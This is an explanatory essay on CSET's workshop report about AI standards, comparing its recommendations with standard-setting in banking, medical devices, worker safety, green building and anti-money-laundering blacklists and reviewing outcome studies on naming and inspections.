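# CSET's "Repurposing the Wheel": lessons for AI standards from other industries

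## What the report is and how it was made

*Repurposing the Wheel: Lessons for AI Standards* is a workshop report by Mina Narayanan, Alexandra Seymour, Heather Frase and Karson Elmgren. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that works on technology and national security, published it in November 2023. The report draws lessons for people who write artificial intelligence standards from banking, worker safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices, where standards are already well established. It presents six findings and eleven recommendations, most of them addressed to parts of the US government.

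"Repurposing the Wheel" starts from the premise that standard-setting is a long-standing practice. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body whose members are national standards organisations, has issued more than 24,000 standards. People working on AI could study how other industries set standards before inventing their own procedures.

### Standards and the checks on them

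A standard is an agreed rule, guideline or characteristic for a product or process, meant for repeated use. For example, engineers might agree on a written standard for bicycle helmets that limits the shock to a dummy head inside the helmet when it is dropped onto a steel anvil from a set height. Conformity assessment means showing that a particular helmet meets the standard. ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define it as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The manufacturer may run the drop test itself or pay a laboratory to do it. In certification, an independent body attests in writing that the model passed and lets the manufacturer print a mark on the shell.

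A buyer who trusts the mark is trusting the certifier, so someone has to check the certifier too. In accreditation, a higher body, often a national one, examines whether certifiers are competent and apply the standard consistently. Narayanan and colleagues explain that without accreditation, companies can shop around for the most lenient certifier, and the standard may lose its force. For example, a helmet maker whose model failed at one laboratory would try another.

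Many standards are voluntary, but a government can make one binding by referring to it in a law. Standards also differ in what they govern. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) uses a taxonomy with categories for terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. Much of the argument over AI standards is about the difference between process standards and performance standards. The drop test is a testing and performance standard. A rule that the helmet factory must log complaints and review them every year would be a process standard, and the factory could follow it without knowing anything about the drop test.

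In the United States, the central body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST writes guidance and develops measurement methods, but it does not regulate. In January 2023 it issued the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping, for example, means working out the setting in which a system will operate and how harm might arise there, including from interactions between people and systems. The AI RMF helps organisations structure their work on risk, but it does not give them a pass mark.

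### Why AI standards were slow to emerge

Narayanan and colleagues describe two obstacles to setting AI standards. First, people disagree about what AI is, so they struggle to find measures everyone would accept. Second, the technology changes fast and varies by use, so a standard tied to one system architecture may not stay useful for long or may fit few other systems. The stakes also vary, because uses range from online shopping to weapons.

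The second reason, speed, seems weightier than the lack of an agreed definition. Hospitals and software makers could agree on how to test a program that reads X-rays without first agreeing on what counts as AI. *Repurposing the Wheel* also does without a single definition, and its recommendations are meant to fit many of the existing ones. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI responds to proposals from its members, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes the process as quite slow. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they may start sooner, and five years before the report came out, only the first GPT model existed.

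### The workshop

CSET ran the workshop with the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. In five sessions between July and October 2022, invited speakers presented the cases to a working group drawn from universities, companies, nonprofits, and US and international government organisations. The members had expertise in areas such as risk management, testing, defence and security, and most had already applied it to AI. For each industry, the organisers tried to estimate how much time and effort the steps of standard-setting took, and to identify which parties each step needed and what had gone well or badly. In the last session, the participants identified common themes and brainstormed opportunities for AI. The report's findings build on those themes.

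"Repurposing the Wheel" credits five presenters by name: a financial-services lawyer, a former official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, the US regulator of medical devices), a physician-researcher, a director at the British standards body BSI, and a safety executive from the waste and recycling industry. The list is partial. It includes no evident cybersecurity specialist and nobody from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator), although government speakers took part in the worker-safety case. Readers therefore cannot always tell whose experience is behind a remark attributed to "the presenter".

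The workshop's last session took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the group met before chatbots dominated the policy debate, although the published report discusses ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to CSET, the workshop and many of the recommendations were complete before President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Narayanan and colleagues then adapted the recommendations to the order and presented several as ways of carrying it out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later papers have cited the report as general background. For example, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* repeats the statement in the report's abstract that standards "enable good governance practices by establishing consistent measurement and norms for interoperability".

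A workshop like this is a good way to learn how things work. A former regulator can explain how a device gets from an application to the market and where the process falls short. Someone who runs safety for an industry can describe practical obstacles that you would miss by only reading the rules, such as the price of a standards document or the wait for a new rule. A mixed group may also come up with ideas for AI that no single specialist would have had.

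Listening to speakers is a poor way to learn how well standards work. Speakers told the group that a new OSHA rule can take 10 to 12 years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found an average of more than seven years between 1981 and 2010. Both figures can be right, but only the second describes the usual case. It is even harder to learn whether a rule prevented any injuries, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They note that it is difficult to credit green building standards with saving resources, because developers already had commercial reasons to do so and were under public pressure. Cybersecurity standards are hard to evaluate because attackers keep changing their methods. Narayanan and colleagues suggest starting with simple measures, such as comparing how often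 different organisations suffer incidents. Even that comparison would make a standard look more effective than it is if the firms that adopted it were already more careful.

The choice of cases limits the lessons in another way. The organisers looked for fields with well-established standards, which is sensible if the aim is to find a working model. The cases do include failures, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious harm after inadequate testing. But the selection excluded any industry that tried to agree on standards and gave up, so readers cannot tell from the five cases how often such efforts succeed or whether these histories are typical.

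### The objection that nobody can verify AI safety

Others have also looked to established industries and earlier technologies for lessons about AI. In *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) studied established sectors for ways to make AI rules and systems work together. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) draw on the history of earlier digital technologies to argue that voluntary private standards are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI, because the ideal is out of reach.

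An earlier effort drew the sharpest criticism of the approach. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* in May 2023, six months before the report came out. He offered at least $75 an hour for studies of standards similar to what AI might need, including ones that had failed. One of his examples was bond credit ratings, where outside certifiers misjudged the risk and supposedly conservative institutions took on too much of it.

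The call ran on the forum LessWrong as *Seeking Paid Case Studies on Standards*, where a commenter pointed to a difficulty with comparing AI to other industries. In some fields people more or less agree on what counts as safe and how to check it, but nobody really knows how to check a sufficiently powerful AI system, and experts disagree even about what kind of evidence would be enough. AI developers have no test they trust as much as helmet makers trust the drop test. The commenter asked whether any industry had written useful standards while still confused about what safety required. A year later, Karnofsky (2024) reported in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* that the call had produced several dozen studies. He published links to those he had permission to share, but had not yet written up his own reflections on them.

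Later research has supported the commenter's view. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the January 2025 edition of a recurring assessment by an international group of experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model can pass the current tests and still be unsafe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic tests of the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) as limited and unstandardised, and adds that some faults may appear only in real use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), from October, notes that a test may show that a system can do something dangerous without showing when the system would attempt it or how reliably it would succeed. In slides from a March webinar, NIST (2026) still listed measurement among the challenges its AI programme was working on.

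A member of JTC 21, the European committee writing standards in support of the EU's AI Act, replied on LessWrong that experts can always decline to agree. If they find no evidence-based way to show that a kind of system is safe enough, the standard will give that system no way to comply, and the developer cannot sell it where the law requires compliance. The commenter conceded that the Act offers other routes to market, but said that all of them involve expert scrutiny. This works only where a law backs the standard. Developers can ignore a voluntary standard they cannot meet, and Narayanan and colleagues warn that few developers may adopt one that is too strict.

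A more useful reply is that many safety practices in other industries do not depend on a settled test. A register of head injuries, sorted by helmet model, would be useful even while engineers still disagreed about which anvils to use in impact tests, and it might help settle the disagreement. NIST made a similar division in a 2024 plan for AI standards, which *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* summarises. NIST considered incident response plans ready to standardise, but thought interpretability techniques, which explain how a model arrives at its output, needed more scientific groundwork. It also counted shared testing practices as ready. This does not contradict the objection, because developers can agree on how to run and report a test long before they agree on what result would make a system safe.

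Revision is another procedure that AI can borrow early. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends regular review of security standards, with continuing input from the teams who meet new attacks in practice, because the systems and the attacks keep changing. There is also a precedent for the commenter's case of an industry that could not reduce safety to a checklist. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that a regulator still needs the expertise to judge the argument, and that the argument may leave out important dangers.

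Audits are harder to carry over. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that risk management and reproducible technical checks can give assessors stable evidence of conformity even while the models remain poorly understood. That may well be so, but conformity is only as useful as the standard itself. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that testing standards supply the metrics for performance standards, which in turn allow people to define an effective safeguard. An auditor can already check that a developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, but cannot yet tell whether they were the right tests. In November 2025, the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still found it often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. A certificate of safety would require tests that do not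 yet exist, so for now the procedures most worth borrowing are those that produce evidence about harm, such as incident reporting.

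## The five case studies and the eleven recommendations

Narayanan and colleagues tie their recommendations to what the five industries do well or badly. They begin with banking and cybersecurity, where one organisation's failure can spread to others that depend on it. They call this systemic risk.

### Banks and software supply chains

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, based at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), scores the world's largest banks every year on how much damage their failure would do. The score gives equal weight to five categories: size, cross-border activity, ties to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, and complexity. Under the rules that BIS publishes, the score does not account for how likely a bank is to fail.

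Suppose a bank scores 200 for size, 300 for cross-border activity, 250 for its ties to other firms, 400 for being hard to replace and 100 for complexity, for an average of 250. Under the BIS thresholds, a bank counts as systemically important at 130, and one between 230 and 329, like this one, must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more). The extra capital ranges from 1% in the lowest band to 3.5% in the highest, which was empty when BIS published *The G-SIB framework* (2018). If a bank reached the top band, the committee would add another above it, so banks would still have a reason not to grow more important. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026) counts 29 systemically important banks on the November 2025 list.

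Another standard deals with what happens if one of these banks fails anyway. The Financial Stability Board (2015), which coordinates national financial authorities, requires them to have enough "total loss-absorbing capacity". This consists of capital and debt that the authorities can write off or turn into shares, so that investors rather than taxpayers bear the losses. The Board explains that the debt should be long-term so that lenders cannot pull their money out just before a collapse.

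Narayanan and colleagues describe this standard as a range of debt percentages from which each bank may choose. Their presenter said that banks typically pick the highest permitted ratio of debt to assets because it is the most profitable, though riskier. They conclude that if a standard permits a range and one end is more profitable, most firms will choose that end.

This account does not match the published standard, which sets minimums but no maximum. The Financial Stability Board set the minimum at 16% of risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18% from 2022, with later deadlines for banks based in emerging markets. Banks must also meet a second minimum, now 6.75% of a broader measure of their exposures.

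Narayanan and colleagues may have had an earlier draft in mind. In *Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity*, a speech he gave as a Bank of England official, Gracie (2014) described a proposed range of 16% to 20%. The 16% consisted of the 8% required minimum and another 8% to replace a failing bank's capital, all of which was assumed to be lost. But the Financial Stability Board planned to fix a single point within the range before finishing the standard, so banks would not have chosen their own figure. A range remains for the capacity that a bank sets aside for its large foreign subsidiaries, which is 75% to 90% of what they would need if they stood alone. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Guiding Principles on the Internal Total Loss-absorbing Capacity of G-SIBs (‘Internal TLAC’)* (2016), the authority in the subsidiary's country, not the bank, picks the figure after consulting the bank's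 home authority.

The mistake also reverses the incentive. Debt that counts towards this standard protects the public but costs banks money, so a bank trying to save would hold as little as possible. It is unclear how many do. The ABA Banking Journal (2019) reported that a review found all the relevant banks met the required ratios, but this doesn't show whether most were just above the minimum or well clear of it. *US G-Sibs ease off TLAC build as buffers plateau* reports that six US banks ended 2025 with their smallest loss-absorbing buffers since at least 2022, but those buffers may still be comfortable. The lesson is still sensible, though the banking standard is weak evidence for it. If an AI standard let developers run anywhere between 100 and 10,000 tests before a release, a developer in a hurry would probably run 100.

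In cybersecurity, weaknesses spread through the software supply chain. A company's program may contain code from dozens of suppliers and volunteers, and a flaw in any of it can make the program vulnerable. In 2021 an executive order told NIST to issue guidance on securing this chain for software the government buys. Narayanan and colleagues list several obstacles to carrying it out. Suppliers differ too much for one set of security measures to suit them all, and nobody has settled what makes a supplier trustworthy. Governments also increasingly require companies to keep data within national borders, which can hide information that others need to check the software.

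AI models have the same weakness. Anyone can copy an openly available model and build on it, and the copies can pull in updates from the original, so one malicious update could reach many users. A closed model can spread its flaws too. When the report came out, Instacart's shopping assistant, the business tool EinsteinGPT and Snapchat's chatbot all used GPT-4, so a defect in GPT-4 would probably have appeared in all three.

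Recommendation 1 is that owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, track how their AI systems depend on one another and on outside suppliers. Narayanan and colleagues want them to develop measurable indicators like those for banks, including whether a substitute is available and how many jurisdictions use the system. Operators would publish the indicators in "profiles", which adapt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to a particular use, so that others could copy them at lower cost.

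Recommendation 2 concerns guidance on AI risk for federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees those agencies for the White House, was about to issue the guidance with the president's science and technology office. Narayanan and colleagues wanted the guidance to make agencies consider how a supplier's failure could affect their systems, and how their own failures could affect others. Agencies would also write down in advance when to override a system, recall it or shut it down.

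The Basel Committee can compare banks because it gets the same figures from all of them. A water company may know which model its software uses, but it can't tell how many power stations rely on the same one. Narayanan and colleagues leave this problem for later, when NIST or another agency would develop common measures for whole networks of organisations. Until then, each operator could describe its own dependence on a model, but nobody could combine those descriptions into a total.

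### Medical devices and predicate creep

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by how much harm they could do. Class I carries the least risk. Class III is mostly life-supporting or implanted devices, such as pacemakers. These must always go through testing, even if they closely resemble existing products, and the FDA keeps evaluating them after they reach the market.

A new kind of device normally faces a demanding review, because nobody has data on how it performs. The De Novo route is a faster option for new devices that are reasonably safe and effective, and it places them in Class I or II.

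Makers of many other devices get them to market by arguing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. This means that the new device has the same intended use and either the same technological characteristics or new ones that raise no new concerns about safety or effectiveness. For example, the maker of a new blood-pressure monitor could compare it with an existing one and show that the new monitor's different battery creates no new hazard. Narayanan and colleagues explain that this works because engineers can usually trace a device's risks to known features. Electrocution, for instance, requires a current above a certain strength.

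The weakness is predicate creep, in which a device can change many times without a new approval, provided each change looks harmless by itself. The changes may interact, and the latest version may have little in common with the one originally tested. Some predicates are older than the current system and never went through it. The workshop's presenters mentioned a proposal to rule out predicates more than ten years old. However, older devices tend to be simpler, better understood and less prone to recalls, so the cut-off could remove some of the safest points of comparison.

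Narayanan and colleagues give three reasons why equivalence fits AI badly. Developers keep adjusting their models, before and after release, so the predicate soon stops being a useful comparison. Researchers poorly understand how a change in training data or model size affects behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether a change raises new concerns. And two systems that were equivalent in the laboratory may behave differently in different settings, even if nobody alters them. Narayanan and colleagues think equivalence may hold, roughly, only for systems that are not yet in use.

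The lack of understanding seems the hardest of these to work around. A regulator could handle constant adjustment by testing more often, and different settings by monitoring systems in use. But if nobody can tell which changes are dangerous, a regulator cannot safely approve any of them without review.

Small changes to a model can add up. Suppose a model that reads X-rays is wrong 1% of the time, and a regulator accepts any update that raises the error rate by no more than a tenth of its previous level. If every update uses the full allowance, the rate is 1.1% after the first update, 1.21% after the second and about 2.6% (1% × 1.1¹⁰) after the tenth. The model is then wrong more than two and a half times as often as the version the regulator first approved, even though every update passed. This is a worst case, because developers usually update a model to improve it, but an update that improves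 most answers can still make some kinds of error more common.

Comparing each version with the original would catch the problem early, because the second update would already fail under the same allowance. The accumulated difference would also be easier to detect than the change from a single update. In a test on 1,000 X-rays, the first update would raise the expected number of errors from 10 to 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the tenth version would make about 26 errors.

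Recommendation 3 is that the Department of Defense should match its testing of AI to risk. The department often decides how thoroughly to test a system based on the system's cost or how it is bought. A system that costs at least $3.065 billion to procure, in 2020 dollars, counts as a major programme and gets more test planning, resources and oversight. Price was a reasonable guide to importance when the most important systems were ships and aircraft, but a cheap AI program can do great harm if it misidentifies a target or gives a commander bad advice. Narayanan and colleagues therefore want separate thresholds for AI, but they do not propose any. One possibility, suggested by the FDA's classes, is to base the thresholds on what happens if the system fails.

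Recommendation 4 calls for government agencies to set up procedures for retesting AI systems as they change, and to share those procedures with one another. People would review any AI system that affects safety or rights at least once a year, and also after a significant change to the system or its use. Agencies would introduce new features gradually, because larger models sometimes gain abilities that nobody predicted. They would also record which changes call for a new test. Agencies might otherwise have to guess which changes should trigger a test, so NIST and others would study how small changes affect safety and try to find thresholds for re-approval.

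### Worker safety

OSHA, which Congress created in 1970, writes workplace-safety rules that have the force of law. Twenty-two states run their own programs under plans that OSHA has approved, and OSHA can take over if a state falls short of the federal requirements.

A new OSHA rule goes through seven stages, from deciding that one is needed, through a proposal and public comment, to the final text and its aftermath. Narayanan and colleagues note that identifying the need for a rule can take three years or more, which helps explain why the whole process takes more than seven years on average. Once OSHA publishes a rule, workers or businesses almost always challenge it in court for being too lax or too strict. The process is slow even though OSHA does not try to write anything new and relies heavily on standards that private bodies have already agreed on. Industry associations can submit a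 shared opinion without revealing which members hold it, so companies can describe their problems without creating evidence against themselves.

The recommendation comes from how OSHA helps firms comply. Its inspectors usually arrive without notice and can issue fines. Separate staff, called compliance assistance specialists, run seminars and answer questions. In the 2022 financial year they carried out more than 6,200 outreach activities, which reached 2.7 million people. State governments also run a free consultation service for smaller businesses. A consultant visits the site and points out hazards but does not report violations to the inspectors, so a business does not risk a fine for asking for help. Inspections stop until the firm has corrected the problems and the case closes.

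Small AI companies may need similar help. A study for the European Union estimated that a small business without a quality management system would pay a couple of hundred thousand euros to bring one high-risk AI product into compliance. Outside reviews are expensive too. The British standards body BSI charged about $280 an hour to audit the quality management of medical devices and about $480 an hour to review technical documents.

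In Recommendation 5, Narayanan and colleagues ask Congress to create a pilot AI Compliance Assistance Office in the Department of Commerce, which could later expand to other agencies. They suggest placing it in the US Commercial Service, because that agency already works with many American businesses. The office would hire technical experts and get to know companies before there was any federal AI law.

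The comparison with OSHA is weaker here than it looks. OSHA offers companies, among other things, a pause in inspections, which is valuable only because inspectors exist. With no federal AI law to enforce, the new office could give advice but no such protection. It might still have been worth setting up early, since experts take time to hire, but companies would have had less reason to contact it.

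### Green building

The US Green Building Council, a private nonprofit, writes and manages Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), a voluntary standard for buildings. A building must meet targets in areas such as water use, carbon emissions from its materials, and bicycle parking. Developers adopted LEED partly to show that their buildings were green and partly because efficient buildings cost less to run. The US government later made it a baseline for its own buildings.

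Because the council works outside the regulatory process, it can revise LEED quickly as technology changes. Narayanan and colleagues present this as a major advantage of private standards. But their presenter said LEED still suits developing economies poorly and ignores how a building operates over its full life.

Private standards also need accreditation, so that firms cannot shop around for a lenient certifier. In sustainability, national bodies provide this accreditation. For example, the UK Accreditation Service has accredited several schemes for monitoring carbon emissions.

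Recommendation 6 would prepare the same kind of check for AI. OMB would commission a body that does no certification itself to study how accreditation could make certifiers apply AI standards consistently. Narayanan and colleagues would give the job to existing accreditation bodies by default, or alternatively to professional associations for engineering and computing. They warn that whoever does it needs the right incentives and enough skill to judge general-purpose AI, whose risks researchers are only beginning to explore. They also suggest the study could help agencies check AI vendors' claims about their products.

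Under Recommendation 7, professional organisations would protect whistleblowers, collect anonymous reports about AI risks, and set up funds to help smaller businesses buy standards. The funds are needed because US federal rules often refer to private standards that remain under copyright. A business may have to pay hundreds of dollars to read what the law requires, or travel to Washington to see a paper copy. Joining a professional body can reduce the cost. Membership of the American Society of Safety Professionals, for example, costs $180 a year and includes access to industry standards.

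Anonymous reporting could fill a large gap, because the existing AI Incident Database relies on media reports and so misses incidents that companies don't disclose. Narayanan and colleagues want reports that nobody can trace to a company, so that companies will let their staff take part. But this makes it harder to judge whether standards work, because comparing incident rates between organisations, as they suggest elsewhere, requires knowing where the incidents happened. One solution would be for each report to state which standards the unnamed company followed. Whistleblower protection is more difficult, because a professional body can keep an engineer's name secret but can't restore a lost job.

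### Voluntary governance and keeping standards up to date

The remaining recommendations concern ways to influence behaviour without regulation and ways to keep standards from becoming outdated. The first comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Three times a year, it names countries that enforce those standards poorly, on either a grey list or a black list. It monitors grey-listed countries more closely while they fix their problems. It calls on its members to scrutinise dealings with black-listed countries more closely and sometimes to take countermeasures. Narayanan and colleagues consider the lists effective, citing FATF figures that 72 of 98 listed countries made reforms and were removed.

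In Recommendation 8, "Repurposing the Wheel" proposes that the United States start talks in the G7, a group of large advanced economies, about an equivalent for AI. Its grey list would name countries and companies that had engaged in "questionable conduct". Its black list would name those that had a record of unsafe behaviour and resisted changing it, including any that routinely released harmful products. The lists are meant to encourage companies to invest in safety early to avoid the embarrassment of being named.

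The proposal leaves out two things that make the FATF lists work. The FATF judges countries against standards it has already written, whereas "questionable conduct" could mean almost anything until governments agree on rules for AI. Blacklisting by the FATF also makes banks and governments elsewhere more careful about doing business with a country. Narayanan and colleagues propose more monitoring for those on the AI grey list, but do not say what would happen to a company on the AI black list beyond bad publicity. A developer with few competitors might accept the bad publicity.

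NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a gentler example of voluntary governance. NIST wrote it with companies, academics and other parts of government, and released it in February 2014 for operators of critical infrastructure. Many other organisations found it useful, and in April 2018 NIST released a revision that broadened the framework and expanded its guidance on supply chains. Narayanan and colleagues admire the framework but think four years between versions is too long for AI.

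Recommendation 9 is therefore that NIST create an online portal as an unofficial supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework. Companies and others would post technical developments as they happened, such as a jump in AI capabilities or a fall in their cost. NIST would check the quality of the posts and could use the portal to try out wording for the next official version. NIST would get information faster, but it would still have to decide what organisations should do about it. Companies might also be keener to report their advances than their problems.

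In Recommendation 10, Narayanan and colleagues propose that standard-setting bodies hold biannual summits, so that their standards work together and have the intended effects. The model is again green building, where using wood can reduce carbon emissions, but only if it comes from a sustainably managed forest and isn't shipped too far. The Green Building Council therefore works with the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forests. AI standards could overlap in a similar way if hospital and bank regulators each required a different review of the same general-purpose model. Regular meetings could make those reviews complementary instead of conflicting. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that consulting more people makes standards slower to write.

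Recommendation 11 is for NIST to support testbeds for AI standards, which Congress authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Developers would bring their systems to a testbed, where experts would help them check whether they had implemented a standard properly. NIST would learn how easy the standard was to follow and whether it had fallen behind the technology, and could vet proposals for new measures. The testbeds are meant to monitor whether standards are effective, but they would mostly show whether developers can comply. To find out whether compliance prevents harm, NIST would also need to follow the systems after release and compare them with others that did not meet the standard.

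## What outcome studies show about the same five sectors

Researchers have compared listed countries with unlisted ones, inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, and certified buildings with uncertified ones. These comparisons test several lessons that Narayanan and colleagues draw for AI, including the value of publicly naming those who fail to meet standards.

### Naming countries

The count of 72 reformed countries out of 98 on the FATF's lists is a before-and-after measure with no comparison group, so some of the 72 might have reformed anyway. Countries on the grey list have already promised to work with the FATF, so they tend to be willing reformers. Countries must also reform to get off the list, so those that left would be expected to have reformed.

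In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse described a better comparison, of which countries had strong laws against financing terrorism. In 2009, the year before the current listing process began, about 20% of the countries that the FATF never went on to list had such a law, and none of the countries that it later listed did. Five years after being listed, a country was almost certain to have one, compared with about a 25% chance for an unlisted country over the same time. Listed countries were quicker to pass comprehensive laws than countries such as Germany and Brazil.

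Listing probably caused many of these laws, since the countries that started furthest behind finished ahead. But the FATF also told each listed country what to fix and monitored its progress, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of a specific demand. It also doesn't show that crime fell. Morse said that terrorist attacks decline after countries adopt strong laws, but she cautioned that worried governments may also be taking other measures. There is no good data on how much money laundering takes place.

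Narayanan and colleagues call the process "naming and shaming". In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that the pressure comes mainly from banks and investors. Banks must screen risky customers more closely, and the list is a simple way to decide which countries are risky. Payments to a listed country become slower and more expensive, and its own banks then press their government to reform. Morse said in her talk that the countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest, which fits market pressure better than embarrassment as an explanation.

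Researchers disagree about whether FATF listing reduces cross-border lending. Using data from 2010 to 2015, Morse found that it cut such lending to a listed country's banks by around 15%. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets enforce the lists. In later work, they found that Morse's model included only ten listed countries because of gaps in the economic data. Dropping the control variables with gaps let them include all 47 listed countries. The estimated fall then shrank to about 2% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Dropping the same variables in Morse's original sample barely changed her result, so the difference seems to come from which countries were included.

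They suggest that banks have little use for the FATF's lists because they must also check many other lists and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients. On this view, governments reform because they expect to lose money, even if they would not lose any.

Other economists have found substantial losses. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund paper, covers 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It uses machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for, and estimates that inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP when a country was put on the grey list.

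*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, gives the most recent estimate, a smaller fall in inflows of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui also tested for a sudden change on the date the FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or about $25 billion a quarter, the main estimate means losing $325 million to $650 million in a quarter. Kida and Paetzold's estimate, which is also measured against quarterly GDP, would mean losing $1.9 billion.

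A moderate cost seems most likely. Lagarda and Verastegui's check on the publication date helps separate the effect of listing from a country's underlying weaknesses, which rarely change overnight. But it misses any money that left while the FATF was still evaluating the country, so the full cost could be higher. They also found that inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. None of these estimates shows whether listing reduces money laundering.

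### Naming employers

OSHA provides cleaner evidence on publicity, because a penalty cutoff determined which employers it was likely to name. In 2009 the agency told its offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. A factory fined $41,000 was probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but it was much more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA did not announce the rule, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below the cutoff.

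In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to measure how other workplaces reacted and found that they improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

In an earlier draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) studied the 29 states then under federal OSHA and found that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of the named employer. The draft estimated that a press release was worth at least 40 inspections, not 210. Johnson probably reached the larger number by counting workplaces further away. In slides for a later talk, Johnson (2022) reported improvements up to 50 kilometres away.

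Publicity could not replace inspections, however many inspections it matched in effect, because OSHA's press releases described violations that its inspectors had found, and the employers who read them knew that an inspector could visit them too. The cutoff can be used to measure the effect of publicity only for penalties near $40,000, so it does not show whether naming an employer with a $1 million penalty would have a larger effect.

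According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of Johnson's paper, workplaces improved a great deal in areas with strong unions but not at all in areas with weak ones. This is probably because workers with bargaining power could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions.

An AI blacklist would need someone in a position like that of banks, which pay attention to a country's risk partly because regulators punish careless screening. Morse said that fines for failures in money-laundering controls came to almost $2 billion in 2021. An AI list might have a similar effect if hospitals, insurers or government buyers had to justify using a listed company's model. Without that duty, customers who liked the product could ignore the list.

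The proposed AI grey list would also need a clear threshold, which it lacks. Morse attributes part of the FATF list's credibility to its rule that a country becomes eligible for listing after a certain number of failing ratings. OSHA's offices also followed a numerical threshold.

Even a well-designed list could hurt people it isn't aimed at. Morse described how some banks stopped serving poor countries altogether, leaving Vanuatu and Nauru for a time with no international bank willing to work there. An AI list might lead cautious buyers to avoid every small developer in a listed country, including the careful ones. The slow recovery after delisting suggests that a mistaken listing could do lasting damage.

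### Inspecting workplaces

Narayanan and colleagues put more weight on OSHA's advice than on its inspections, although the evidence on inspections is much stronger. Their outreach figures measure how much OSHA's advisers did, not whether anyone became safer.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Random selection matters because agencies normally inspect the workplaces they are worried about, which makes inspected workplaces look dangerous even if the inspections help.

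Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales. However, 409 workplaces in one state is a small sample for measuring serious injuries, which are rare.

The same three researchers later ran a much larger test with federal data, covering 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces. OSHA had used a lottery to decide which of them to inspect. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports in its summary, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and for those the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per workplace.

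The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. But OSHA also inspected 24% of the comparison workplaces within the next three years, so the comparison would understate the effect of inspections. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, or 9%, over five years.

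Inspections look worthwhile even at the smaller estimate of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or $4,250 per injury avoided. That figure excludes what employers spent fixing the hazards, but serious injuries are also expensive.

Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect. Sending inspectors wherever they expected the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many as a more complicated method that predicted where an inspection would prevent the most. This supports the argument of Narayanan and colleagues that testing should follow risk. It also shows why a regulator needs records of past harm, since OSHA could not rank workplaces by expected injuries without them.

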